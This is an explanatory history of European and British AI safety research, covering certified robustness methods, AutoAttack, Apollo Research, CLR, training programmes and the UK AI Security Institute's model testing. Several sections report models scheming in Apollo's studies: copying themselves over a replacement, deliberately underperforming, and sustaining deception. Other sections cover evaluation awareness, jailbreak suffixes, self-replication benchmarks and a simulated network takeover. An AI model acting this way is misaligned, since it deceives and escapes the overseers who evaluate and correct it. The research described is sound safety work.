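In June 2018, two months after the ELLIS letter, Holger Hoos of Leiden University, Morten Irgens of Oslo Metropolitan University and Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence launched the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE), since renamed CAIRNE. Like ELLIS's founders, they feared a brain drain, but they wanted to support every branch of AI. CLAIRE's *FAQ* gives the example of automated reasoning, in which a computer derives conclusions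 by logic. Engineers already use it to check chip designs. ELLIS's founders replied that machine learning was driving the current advances and offered the best chance of approaching human-level intelligence.

CLAIRE was also much less selective. By March 2020 it had more than 350 research groups and institutes, according to Leiden University's *Major win for CLAIRE in 50 million euro round of “seed funding”* (2020). Riksen's *Toward a vibrant and exciting AI scene* (2018) quotes Hoos as saying he did not want "a new elite institute that draws all the good people away", because that would deprive countries of their leading researchers. For instance, if a Portuguese university's best professor moved to Tübingen, the professor would still be in Europe but would no longer be teaching students in Portugal.

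CLAIRE wanted a central facility for up to 800 researchers at a time, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. Hoos told Times Higher Education that the facility would have computers and support staff but no permanent academics, so visitors would keep their posts at their home institutions. ELLIS preferred a network of sites, and its scientific coordinator doubted that a single organisation could meet all the needs that people now label AI.

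The ELLIS founders defended selection by arguing that outstanding researchers were harder to find than money, and that only such people attract others. A country that spread its budget evenly might therefore keep none of them. They also expected part-time fellowships to reach excellent people anywhere in Europe.

ELLIS's membership figures partly support both sides. At the end of 2025, more than half its members worked in Germany, Britain, Italy or France. The eight central and eastern European EU countries on its list together had 86 members, the same number as Finland alone. But Germany and Britain had strong departments before ELLIS existed, so these figures do not show that ELLIS made the concentration worse. Most members belong to no ELLIS site and stay at their own universities, and the network now has units in Poland, Bulgaria and Ukraine. Hoos's objection therefore applies more to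 the two institutes, which recruit people to move, than to the rest of the network.

ELLIS and CLAIRE soon endorsed each other's proposals, and CLAIRE announced a joint campaign for shared computers "at Google scale". In 2021 they shared a German prize of €100,000. Hoos noted in Leiden University's *CLAIRE wins prestigious Artificial Intelligence prize* (2021) that many ELLIS researchers also belonged to CLAIRE.

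### ELSA and what "safe" meant

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) was the ELLIS community's main joint project on safety. Mario Fritz coordinated it from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken. The European Union gave about €7.5 million, and Britain and Switzerland another €2.5 million, according to ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022). The 26 founding members included Oxford, ETH Zurich and the chip company Nvidia. An equal split would have given each member about €128,000 a year over the original three years, enough for one or two researchers. In 2018, Open Philanthropy had given the Future of Humanity Institute a single grant larger than ELSA's total funding.

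ELSA's founders came from Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Britain (University of Freiburg, *Fifteen research institutions and universities join the renowned Network of Excellence “ELSA”*). An expansion that began in June 2025 added fifteen members, some in Austria, Czechia, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Ukraine. The Commission extended the project by a year, to August 2026. By then ELSA had produced more than 200 publications, according to Angelov's *ELSA* (2026). It had also given twelve small companies €60,000 each, according to the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona (*European Research Network of Excellence “ELSA” Extended until August 2026*, 2025).

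Research.fi's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI* gives the names of ELSA's three research programmes: "technical robustness and safety", "privacy preserving techniques and infrastructures" and "human agency and oversight". Two of these names also appear as requirements in the ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019. Each programme had a large problem to work on, and a hospital could have all three:

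- Robustness guarantees: can the hospital prove that a slightly noisy scan will get the same diagnosis as a clean one?
- Private and robust collaborative learning: can several hospitals train a model together without showing each other their patients' records, even if one of them supplies bad data?
- Human control: can a doctor understand the model's advice well enough to overrule it?

In all three cases the danger comes from noise, an attacker, a leak or careless use, rather than from a capable model working against its developers. The third is the closest to alignment, but an overseer who can overrule a diagnosis may not be able to recognise a deceptive plan.

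In June 2023, after several open letters had warned that AI might cause human extinction, the ELLIS board published *Our view on the global conversation about the societal risks of AI*. The board conceded that nobody could rule out such a disaster, but argued that attention to a "hypothetical" uncontrollable AI might distract people from discrimination, lost privacy, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. The statement did not claim to speak for all of ELLIS, and the Tübingen institute has since opened a group for AI safety and alignment. The board's argument depends on the idea that worrying about one danger means neglecting another. The board gave no evidence for this, and some work helps with both kinds of danger. For example, a reliable way to test a model before its release is useful whether the danger is bias or deception.

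### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would see no difference that matters. For images, researchers usually limit how far each pixel may change. If x is the original image, x′ the altered one and ε the limit, then x′ is an adversarial example when:

|x′ − x| ≤ ε for every pixel, and the model classifies x correctly but x′ wrongly

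For example, if brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and ε is 0.03, no pixel may change by more than 3 per cent of the full range. A person might not notice the changes, but an unprotected classifier will often misclassify the image.

Researchers can test a model by attacking it, which means searching for adversarial examples. If they find one, the model is not robust for that image, but if they don't, either the model is robust or they may have searched badly. To be sure the model is robust, they need a certificate, a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within the limit. They cannot get one by trying every altered image, because there are far too many.

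### Certifying a two-neuron network

Interval propagation is the simplest way to get a certificate. It computes the range of values that each number in the network could take, rather than the values for a single image.

Suppose a car's camera reduces a road sign to two numbers, x1 and x2, for the brightness of two patches. A tiny network then computes:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 − h2

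ReLU, a function used in many neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. If y is positive, the car classifies the sign as a stop sign, and otherwise as a speed limit sign. For a stop sign with x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.3, h1 is 0.8 and h2 is 0.2, so y is 0.6 and the car stops.

Now let each brightness change by up to 0.1, so that x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.4.

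- The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and so does h1.
- The difference x1 − x2 is lowest at 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and highest at 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.4.
- The lowest possible y is the lowest h1 minus the highest h2, or 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

Since y stays positive, no change of this size can make the car misread the sign, and checking this for infinitely many altered signs took only a few additions.

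If each brightness may change by 0.2, x1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.5, so h1 lies between 0.4 and 1.2. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.6, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.6 after ReLU. The method's lower bound on y is then 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it cannot provide a certificate.

But no real sign could produce that result, because h1 is 0.4 only when x1 is 0.3, and h2 is 0.6 only when x1 is 0.7. The true minimum of y is 0.2, so the network is robust, but interval propagation cannot prove it. In a network with many layers, these errors accumulate until the ranges are too wide to be useful.

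Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich developed AI2 (2018), a system that applied abstract interpretation, a technique for proving that computer programs are free of certain errors, to neural networks that classify images. AI2 could represent a network's possible values with geometric shapes that record how the values rise and fall together, rather than with a separate range for each value. The shapes exclude many impossible combinations, such as a single value being both 0.3 and 0.7.

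DeepPoly (2019), from the same group, gives each neuron an upper and a lower bound that are straight-line functions of the layer before, then traces those bounds back to the input. In the example, h1 is always equal to x1 + x2, because that sum is never negative. For h2, DeepPoly draws a line from the point where x1 − x2 is −0.2 and h2 is 0 to the point where both are 0.6:

h2 ≤ 0.75 × (x1 − x2) + 0.15

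It then substitutes this into the formula for y:

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.75 × (x1 − x2) − 0.15 = 0.25 × x1 + 1.75 × x2 − 0.15

The right-hand side is lowest when x1 is 0.3 and x2 is 0.1, which gives 0.075 + 0.175 − 0.15 = 0.1. This bound is below the true minimum of 0.2 but still positive, so DeepPoly certifies the sign, which interval propagation could not do. DeepPoly succeeds because it keeps x1 in the formula until the end, so x1 must have the same value everywhere it appears.

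The extra precision takes more computing. Researchers can make certification easier by training a network to keep its ranges narrow, as DeepMind did with interval propagation in 2018. Such networks usually classify ordinary images less accurately, though. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that networks that differ only in the random numbers used in training can differ greatly in provable robustness, so a company that retrains its model has to certify it again.

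### AutoAttack

Most published defences against adversarial examples had no certificate of robustness. Researchers instead attacked their own models and reported how often the models still gave the right answer. A weak or badly configured attack therefore produced a better score.

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen built AutoAttack, a standard test of robustness described in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four different attacks with fixed settings, so nobody can adjust them to favour a defence. A model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four. The variety matters because some attacks fail badly on certain models while at least one of the others still works.

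Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from papers at leading conferences. All but one were less accurate under attack than reported, often by more than 10 percentage points, and several defences did not work. Referees had accepted the papers without catching these problems.

AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranked more than 120 defended models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard made results comparable, but a good score is only evidence that AutoAttack's four attacks failed. RobustBench therefore also lists the best known estimate of each model's robustness, which may come from a stronger attack. The 2022 paper automated the selection and combination of attacks, which Croce and Hein had done by hand for AutoAttack.

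### From images to language models

Testing models by attacking them also worked well for language models. In 2023 American researchers automatically generated pieces of text that made chatbots answer harmful requests they had been trained to refuse, much as earlier attacks had searched for changes to pixels. Evaluators of language models have since had to learn, as AutoAttack had shown, that a safeguard may pass its developer's own tests but fail somebody else's. Some of the researchers also moved to language models, including Maksym Andriushchenko, who had helped develop one of AutoAttack's four attacks and later joined the ELLIS institute in Tübingen to work on their safety.

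Certificates have been much harder to transfer to language models. These models are far larger than the networks that AI2 and DeepPoly certified, and they rely on attention, an operation that sets how much each word affects the others. Attention multiplies uncertain values together, so the ranges of possible values widen quickly. Vechev's group published a method for small models with attention in 2021, but researchers were still seeking tighter bounds on attention in November 2026 (*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*).

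*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used this kind of proof to certify parts of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, and describes end-to-end verification at that size as apparently new. Frontier models are probably thousands of times larger. The study examined attention heads, components that each direct the model towards particular earlier words. With ε at 0.0005, one head passed in every case, while another that earlier researchers had assigned the same role passed in 1.7 per cent. With ε at 0.002, all four heads tested failed. The comparison is useful because the two heads had looked alike on unaltered text, but the guarantee covers only very small changes.

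Larger networks can be certified if they are designed for it. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports certified networks with a billion parameters, whose design limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. An ordinary language model has no such limits, so a company could not simply apply the method to a chatbot it had already trained.

Randomised smoothing doesn't require access to a model's internals. Researchers run the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and take the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, they can calculate how much the input can change while the answer very probably stays the same. *CertMoE* (2026) adapts the method to mixture-of-experts language models, which process each piece of text with only a few of their many parts. The method can work on a model of any size, but each answer requires many runs. It also works better for questions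 with a few fixed answers, such as whether a review is favourable, than for open conversation, where every run might produce a different reply.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses a weaker guarantee, which is easier to obtain. It certifies that a model will usually keep its answer when a prompt changes at random, allowing a failure rate of up to 10 per cent in one test. Unmodified models could be certified only on certain tasks and to a limited extent, though correcting a bias in the models considerably raised the share certified. The guarantee could help a company whose customers make typing errors, but it would not stop an attacker, who would look for the prompts on which the model fails.

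The remaining problem is deciding what the certificate should cover, which more computing power would not solve. A slightly darker stop sign is still a stop sign, so it makes sense to certify a model for changes in brightness up to a limit. Language has no obvious equivalent. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and two requests for the same poison may not share a word. Even a perfect certificate of this kind would prove only that a model's answer stays the same, so a misaligned model could have one.

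## Independent organisations and training programmes since 2021

Since 2021, small companies and charities, mostly in London, have taken up alignment research outside the universities. Unlike Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, they can hire people and accept money without a faculty's approval. However, they depend on donors, investors or customers, and several changed their legal form, leaders or plans in 2025 and 2026.

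### Conjecture and Apollo Research

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour opened Conjecture in London in March 2022. According to the EA Forum, most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built language models and gave them away. Conjecture was a for-profit company and raised about $10 million. Its investors included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. It had at least 22 employees in 2023. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the project was ending. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for governments to prevent superintelligence.

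Apollo Research started in 2023 and concentrates on scheming, which *About Apollo* defines as an AI system covertly pursuing misaligned objectives. It began as a nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor, an existing organisation that holds a project's money and lends it legal status. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, an American type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its work was growing and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. The company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer, and raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y. Philanthropy still funds some of its governance work and research.

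Apollo now also sells Watcher, software that monitors AI coding agents and can block their actions, such as leaking a password. Apollo is offering it first to companies that develop or use the most advanced agents, so it could sell to a company whose models it also evaluates. As a safeguard, Apollo reserves the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. The board had three seats in January, and the first mission director was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The other directors can presumably outvote him unless Apollo adds further protections, which it says it is working on.

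Apollo has also expanded in the United States. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), it had three people in a new San Francisco office, hoped to have more than ten there by the end of the year, and planned to open a Washington office in June because the American government had become much more interested in its work. It was still hiring researchers in London. GovAI, which the Future of Humanity Institute's governance researchers formed when they left Oxford, also planned a larger presence in Washington (GovAI, 2025). Both still operate in Britain, but much of their growth is now in America, where most of the frontier laboratories are.

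### Apollo's studies of scheming

In 2024 Apollo tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could reason about itself and about what others believe, two abilities that a schemer would need. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes 14 tasks, some of which required the model to notice that it had to modify itself, while others required it to exploit or create a false belief in somebody else. GPT-4o answered questions about other people's beliefs well but did poorly when it had to act on such reasoning. Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was probably not capable of catastrophic scheming, although it had made only a modest effort to draw out the model's best performance.

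Apollo's best-known study followed in December 2024. The researchers gave six models a goal, often with an instruction to pursue it at all costs, and let them discover during a task that their developers wanted something else. For example, a model might read that the company would soon replace it with one with a different goal, and then find that it could copy itself over its replacement. In another test, a model read that its developers would remove some of its knowledge if it did too well at arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy then fell from 99 to 34 per cent.

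Five of the six models, all except GPT-4o, schemed in at least one of the six tests. OpenAI's o1 was the most persistent, keeping up its deception in more than 85 per cent of follow-up questions.

These results showed that the models could scheme, which until then had been largely a theoretical worry. They did not show how often a model would scheme in ordinary use, and the researchers did not claim that they did. The researchers had set up the conflict, given the model the means to deceive and, in most runs, told it to care about little besides its goal. Scheming was rarer without that instruction, but some models still did it occasionally, so the instruction cannot be the whole explanation.

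In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI reported an attempt to train the behaviour away. They studied covert actions, in which a model deliberately hides or distorts information that matters to the task, as when an accounting assistant notices its own mistake and leaves it out of the report. They taught versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short set of written principles against such behaviour before acting, then tried the models in 26 tests that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

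This is hard to interpret because the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers made a model more aware of being tested, it took fewer covert actions, and when they made it less aware, it took more. They therefore conceded that part of the improvement might come from models recognising the tests.

Evaluation awareness also rose without anti-scheming training, from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during an experimental run that trained a model only to be more capable. If this is typical, companies will make their own tests less reliable by improving their models. The study also could not show how anti-scheming training would affect a model that already had hidden goals, since there was no reason to think o3 or o4-mini had any. Such a model might learn to hide them better.

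By May 2026 Apollo had made evaluations its second priority, because they cannot be used to predict what the next generation of models will do. Its researchers now mainly study how scheming might arise as companies train models on longer tasks. They want to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail.

### Three charities

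The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in London is older than the other organisations. Volunteers founded it in July 2013, and it spent $28,422 in the following year, according to CLR's *Transparency*. It was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, until it became a separate British charity at the end of 2021. It focuses on s-risks, the dangers of advanced AI causing suffering on an enormous scale, and pays particular attention to conflicts between powerful AI systems.

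CLR's executive director, Jesse Clifton, stepped down in January 2025, and one of his two successors left in August. The departures led CLR to cut back its work with people new to the field. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), CLR asked donors for $400,000 to hire up to five people and keep a year's spending in reserve.

CLR contributed to one of the more surprising recent findings about language models, emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. CLR's researchers then led work on a simple remedy, inoculation prompting. Suppose a company has to train a chatbot on old customer-service replies, many of them rude. During training, it adds the instruction "be rude" to each example. The model learns to be rude when asked, and the company removes the instruction before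 customers use the chatbot. Anthropic's researchers found that the technique also stopped models that had learned to cheat at tasks from becoming broadly misaligned.

CLR's other main project, which is more theoretical, is on safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how two parties bargain that leave neither worse off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. Two neighbours disputing a fence might agree beforehand that, if their talks fail, they will accept an expert's prediction of how a court would rule. Each can expect roughly the result a court would have given, and both save the lawyers' fees. CLR wants AI companies to build systems that look for agreements like this, and is drafting proposals for them. It also warns that some attempts to encourage such agreements could undermine them.

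The Cooperative AI Foundation funds related research by others. It became a charity in December 2022, and Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit funder, has promised it $15 million, according to the foundation. In 2024 it received £2.37 million and spent £1.73 million, according to OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation*. In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025), the foundation acknowledges that many of the projects it has funded are unfinished and that it is early to judge their long-term effect.

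The foundation's board has had close links to the AI companies. Its *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2025) shows that Allan Dafoe, who works at DeepMind, chaired the board until May 2025, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was a trustee until March 2025. The law professor Gillian Hadfield then became chair, and Clifton joined the board five months after stepping down at CLR.

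CeSIA, the French Centre for AI Safety, is the nearest equivalent on the Continent to the London groups. It opened in Paris in 2024 as a nonprofit association and does more teaching and policy work than they do. Its staff teach university courses and publish a free textbook. In September 2025 CeSIA helped organise an international appeal for "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that governments should prohibit everywhere.

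### How people enter the field

Many of these organisations have worked from the office of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which opened in September 2023 to support small organisations and individual researchers. When LISA announced itself, its tenants included Apollo, the training programme ARENA and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, was on its advisory board. LISA registered as a charity in January 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance SAFE AI LONDON LTD*.

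Newcomers usually arrive through a short programme. Universities offer few courses on alignment and a doctorate takes years, whereas a physicist or software engineer can try the field for a few weeks and go back if it does not suit them. The main programmes in London and Cambridge teach rather different things:

- ARENA is a course in engineering of four or five weeks. Participants build and train small models, examine their internals and write evaluations. The organisers pay for travel and accommodation instead of a salary.
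- LASR Labs puts people in small teams, each with an experienced supervisor, to write a research paper in about three months. It offered a stipend of £11,000 in 2025.
- MATS, an American programme with a London branch, pairs each participant with a mentor for ten to twelve weeks and pays a stipend. Some stay for an extension of six months or more, and LISA has housed many of them.
- The ERA fellowship in Cambridge pays people to carry out a project over about two months, in policy as well as in technical research.

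Applicants usually fill in a form, and applicants for technical places often take a coding test before an interview. MATS mentors choose their own participants and may set them a research exercise.

Former participants work at AISI, Apollo, the frontier laboratories and elsewhere, and some have started organisations. Hobbhahn took part in MATS before he founded Apollo. In 2025, alumni of GovAI's programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and AISI, among other places. It is hard to tell how much the programmes contributed to such careers, since they select people who would probably have found good jobs anyway. Nobody has published the obvious test, a comparison of participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

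### What one LASR team produced

In September, a team from LASR's winter 2026 cohort and two AISI researchers published EvalDetectBench, a good example of what participants can produce in a few months. Earlier researchers had measured evaluation awareness, but Li and colleagues suspected that the choice of questions and transcripts had distorted the results.

They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Some were ordinary conversations and others were records of agents carrying out tasks. A model read each transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether somebody needed the output for a real task or wanted to assess the model. Its score for the transcript was:

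P(test) = number of answers that indicate a test / number of questions

A transcript scored 0.8 if four out of five answers pointed to a test. The team chose the questions separately for each model from a list of 20, using a fifth of the transcripts to find those that worked best. Choosing them separately mattered because a fixed set of questions had made some models look less aware than they were.

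The team compared 12 models from seven American and Chinese companies by measuring how often each gave a higher score to a randomly chosen test transcript than to a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give a result of 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.89, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 were lowest, at 0.76. The four open-weight models got between 0.78 and 0.81.

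Models can give different answers about the same transcript for sensible reasons. One task asked for a spreadsheet of profits and losses and mentioned that somebody would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the mention of grading as proof that the task was a test. GPT-5.4 answered that the task looked like practical work, since people review work in real offices too.

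The team's most useful finding was that every model judged the real transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural. Which model had written a transcript explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores. The cause was mainly Claude's style rather than its users' requests, which looked the most like tests when the judging models wrote the replies themselves. Taking all the real transcripts from Claude would therefore make them easier to tell from tests, and the models would seem more aware of being tested than they are. Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts from the same family of models as the one under study, and offer a statistical correction for cases where none exist.

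They regard their figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so without being asked. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The question may make a model suspicious, and the public transcripts probably differ from any company's real traffic. The newest models in the study dated from March 2026 and were already six months old when the paper appeared.

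None of the work required access to a model's weights. Li and colleagues estimate that repeating the main experiments would cost about $2,600 in fees to AI companies. Other researchers can run the software on their own tests, so it is more useful than a single set of scores, which will be outdated once the next model is released.

### The dispute over philanthropy

Critics object that these organisations depend on a few rich donors, mostly American, who share one outlook. Many of the donors come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Some of its members give priority to preventing human extinction. The critics argue that if the donors are wrong about which dangers matter, the people they fund have little reason to tell them so, and other problems go unstudied.

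Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave LISA £563,600 in July 2024 and £1,268,000 in March 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025). If this funding stopped, LISA's tenants could lose their office even if their own funding was secure. Coefficient Giving has also supported CLR, as have Macroscopic Ventures and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. CLR had to cut its budget heavily in 2023 when it could not raise enough money.

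Research on conflict between AI systems depends on an even smaller group. The EA Forum post *Macroscopic Ventures* describes reducing such conflict as one of the main aims of the funder of that name, which gave away about $30 million in 2025. Macroscopic supports both CLR and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which has given CLR a grant to study what makes models spiteful. Clifton has led one of these two organisations and now helps to govern the other. None of this is improper, but if Macroscopic lost interest in the subject, much of the London work on it might stop.

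The donors' nationality is the weaker part of the criticism. Jaan Tallinn, who provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is Estonian, and CLR grew out of a Swiss charity. Replacing the American donors with Europeans who hold the same opinions would not change much.

The organisations' defenders reply that public funders were absent or slow. When Conjecture opened in 2022, the British government had no AI safety institute and no dedicated alignment grants. The European Union was funding research on robustness and privacy, but mostly at established universities and institutes. An organisation with four staff and no publications would have struggled to win such a grant, whereas a philanthropist could decide to fund it without that track record. This is a good explanation of how the dependence on philanthropy began, but a weaker justification for it now that AISI makes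 grants for alignment research. Even so, project grants seldom pay for an office or for work that nobody has planned yet.

Organisations can raise money from investors instead of donors, but investors have interests of their own. Macroscopic bought shares in Anthropic in two of its early funding rounds and has since invested in Apollo, which evaluates Anthropic's models. If Macroscopic still holds the Anthropic shares, one of Apollo's owners stands to gain when Anthropic does well. Anthropic's rule against evaluators holding its equity does not obviously cover the evaluators' investors.

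## The UK AI Security Institute as a tester of models, 2023 to 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body with no donors or investors to satisfy, but it depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models. No law requires developers to give it this access, so it can test these models only if the developers agree.

### From taskforce to institute

The institute began in April 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million to spend. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair, and the government later named it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak's government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where it relaunched the taskforce as the AI Safety Institute. Earlier that year the government had published a White Paper on AI that was mostly about encouraging innovation. Viscount Camrose, then a technology minister, acknowledged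 in evidence to Parliament that its tone had perhaps favoured innovation at the expense of safety.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the new body three jobs: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic research on safety, and sharing what it learned. The government did not make it a regulator. Its first test results, published in May 2024 in the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report*, covered models that were already public. The models answered many expert-level questions in chemistry and biology. They could solve simple hacking exercises meant for school pupils but struggled with university-level ones. Basic tricks got past the safeguards of every model tested.

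On 14 February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. In a statement to MPs, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), the government said the new name reflected priorities the team had always had, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It added that the team's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which the department dealt with elsewhere.

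The change did, however, narrow the remit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research charity, objected in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the government had explicitly cut bias from AISI's scope. If a hospital's software gave worse advice to black patients, for instance, somebody else would now have to investigate. AISI gained a team on criminal misuse and closer links with the national security agencies, and it kept its work on misalignment. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, the technology secretary, Kyle, told Parliament that some risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

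### Hiring and access

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it was designed like a start-up inside government. Ordinary civil service pay would not attract many people who could work at a frontier laboratory, so AISI adds an allowance for technical skills. In 2025 it advertised senior research posts at up to £145,000, less than half of which was normal salary. Laboratories can still pay far more, but AISI can offer researchers the chance to compare models from competing companies, including unreleased ones, which they are unlikely to get at any laboratory.

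The AI Security Institute (AISI) needs companies' consent to test their models before release. Leading developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments do this, but the agreement was voluntary and some did not keep to it. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models in time, and asked the next government to name those that had refused (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). Access then improved. The minister Narayan told Parliament that AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, some before release and some after (Narayan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

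### How AISI runs a test

AISI runs many of its evaluations with Inspect, software it wrote and released for free in 2024. Anyone can use Inspect to repeat a published test or write a new one.

A test in Inspect starts with a set of tasks, each with an instruction for the model and, usually, a target answer. In a typical cyber task, the researchers hide a secret code on a practice computer and tell the model to find it, so the target answer is the code.

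The model by itself can only produce text, so it needs agent software to act. The software passes the instruction to the model, which replies with a command, such as listing the files in a folder. Inspect carries out the command in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where mistakes should do no damage, and sends the result back to the model, which then chooses its next command. This continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or the amount of text. The software and the limits affect the result, so a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools or higher limits.

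When the answer to a task is a secret code, scoring is easy because researchers only have to check whether the answer matches. If the task is to write a laboratory protocol, an expert or another AI model has to grade it against a list of criteria. AI graders are cheaper than experts, but researchers must check that their grades agree with the experts' grades.

Language models choose their words partly at random, and the same model may pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Researchers therefore run each task several times. They also report a confidence interval, a range that allows for luck. If a model passes a share p of n independent tasks, an approximate 95 per cent interval is:

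p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For example, if a model passes 30 of 50 tasks, p is 0.6 and the interval runs from about 46 to 74 per cent. Another model that passed 33 might not really be better. Running every task five times would produce 250 results, but putting 250 into the formula would make the interval too narrow, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. Inspect avoids this by averaging the repeats of each task before comparing the tasks.

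### The 32-step attack

AISI's best-known test is a simulated attack on a company's computer network. The model starts with very little access and has to take over the whole network, which involves 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human professional would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps. A newer version finished 6 of 10 attempts in May.

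The formula above is unreliable for samples as small as ten attempts. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 11 to 60 per cent for the April version and 31 to 83 per cent for the newer one. If the two versions were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, the newer one would still get six or more of those successes about 18 per cent of the time. The improvement from April to May is plausible but not certain. It is much clearer that both versions could do something no earlier model had done.

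Long tasks also make small differences in reliability look large. Suppose that a model has the same chance q of getting through each step and cannot recover from a failure. Its chance of finishing is then:

P(finish) = q³²

If q, the chance of completing each step, is 0.90, the model finishes about 3 per cent of the time. It needs a q of about 0.963 to finish 30 per cent of the time and about 0.984 to finish 60 per cent of the time. The calculation is simplified, since in real attacks some steps are harder than others and a model can often try again. But it shows that a model could double its score by becoming only two percentage points more reliable at each step, so a model that looks far from dangerous may not stay that way for long.

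The simulated company was easier to attack than a well-run real one because it had no security staff looking for intruders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The test is good evidence that a model can attack a small, poorly defended network once it has a way in, but weaker evidence that it can attack a well-defended one, such as a bank's.

### Doubling times and self-replication

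AISI also measures progress by how long a human expert would take to do the tasks that models can do alone. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, estimated that this time was doubling about every eight months for cyber tasks. At that rate, it would rise from one hour to nearly three in a year. Models also passed about half of the cyber tasks meant for people with up to a year's experience, compared with under 9 per cent in late 2023. By May 2026 the newest models were ahead of the eight-month trend. These estimates depend on guesses about how long people would take, and they become unreliable once models can do nearly all the tasks in the set.

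AISI also tests for self-replication, in which a model copies itself to another computer and keeps running there without permission. A model that could do this would be hard to switch off. Testing the whole process for real would be unsafe, so AISI divided it into parts and built a safe version of each. Its RepliBench tests, published in 2025, cover obtaining the model's weights, acquiring money and computing power, installing a copy, and keeping the copy running. Sid Black, a co-founder of Conjecture, was the lead researcher.

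RepliBench has 20 families of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the families, and in 9 when the researchers used only the hardest versions. This measure is generous to the model. If its chance of success on a single try is p, then:

P(at least one success in ten) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

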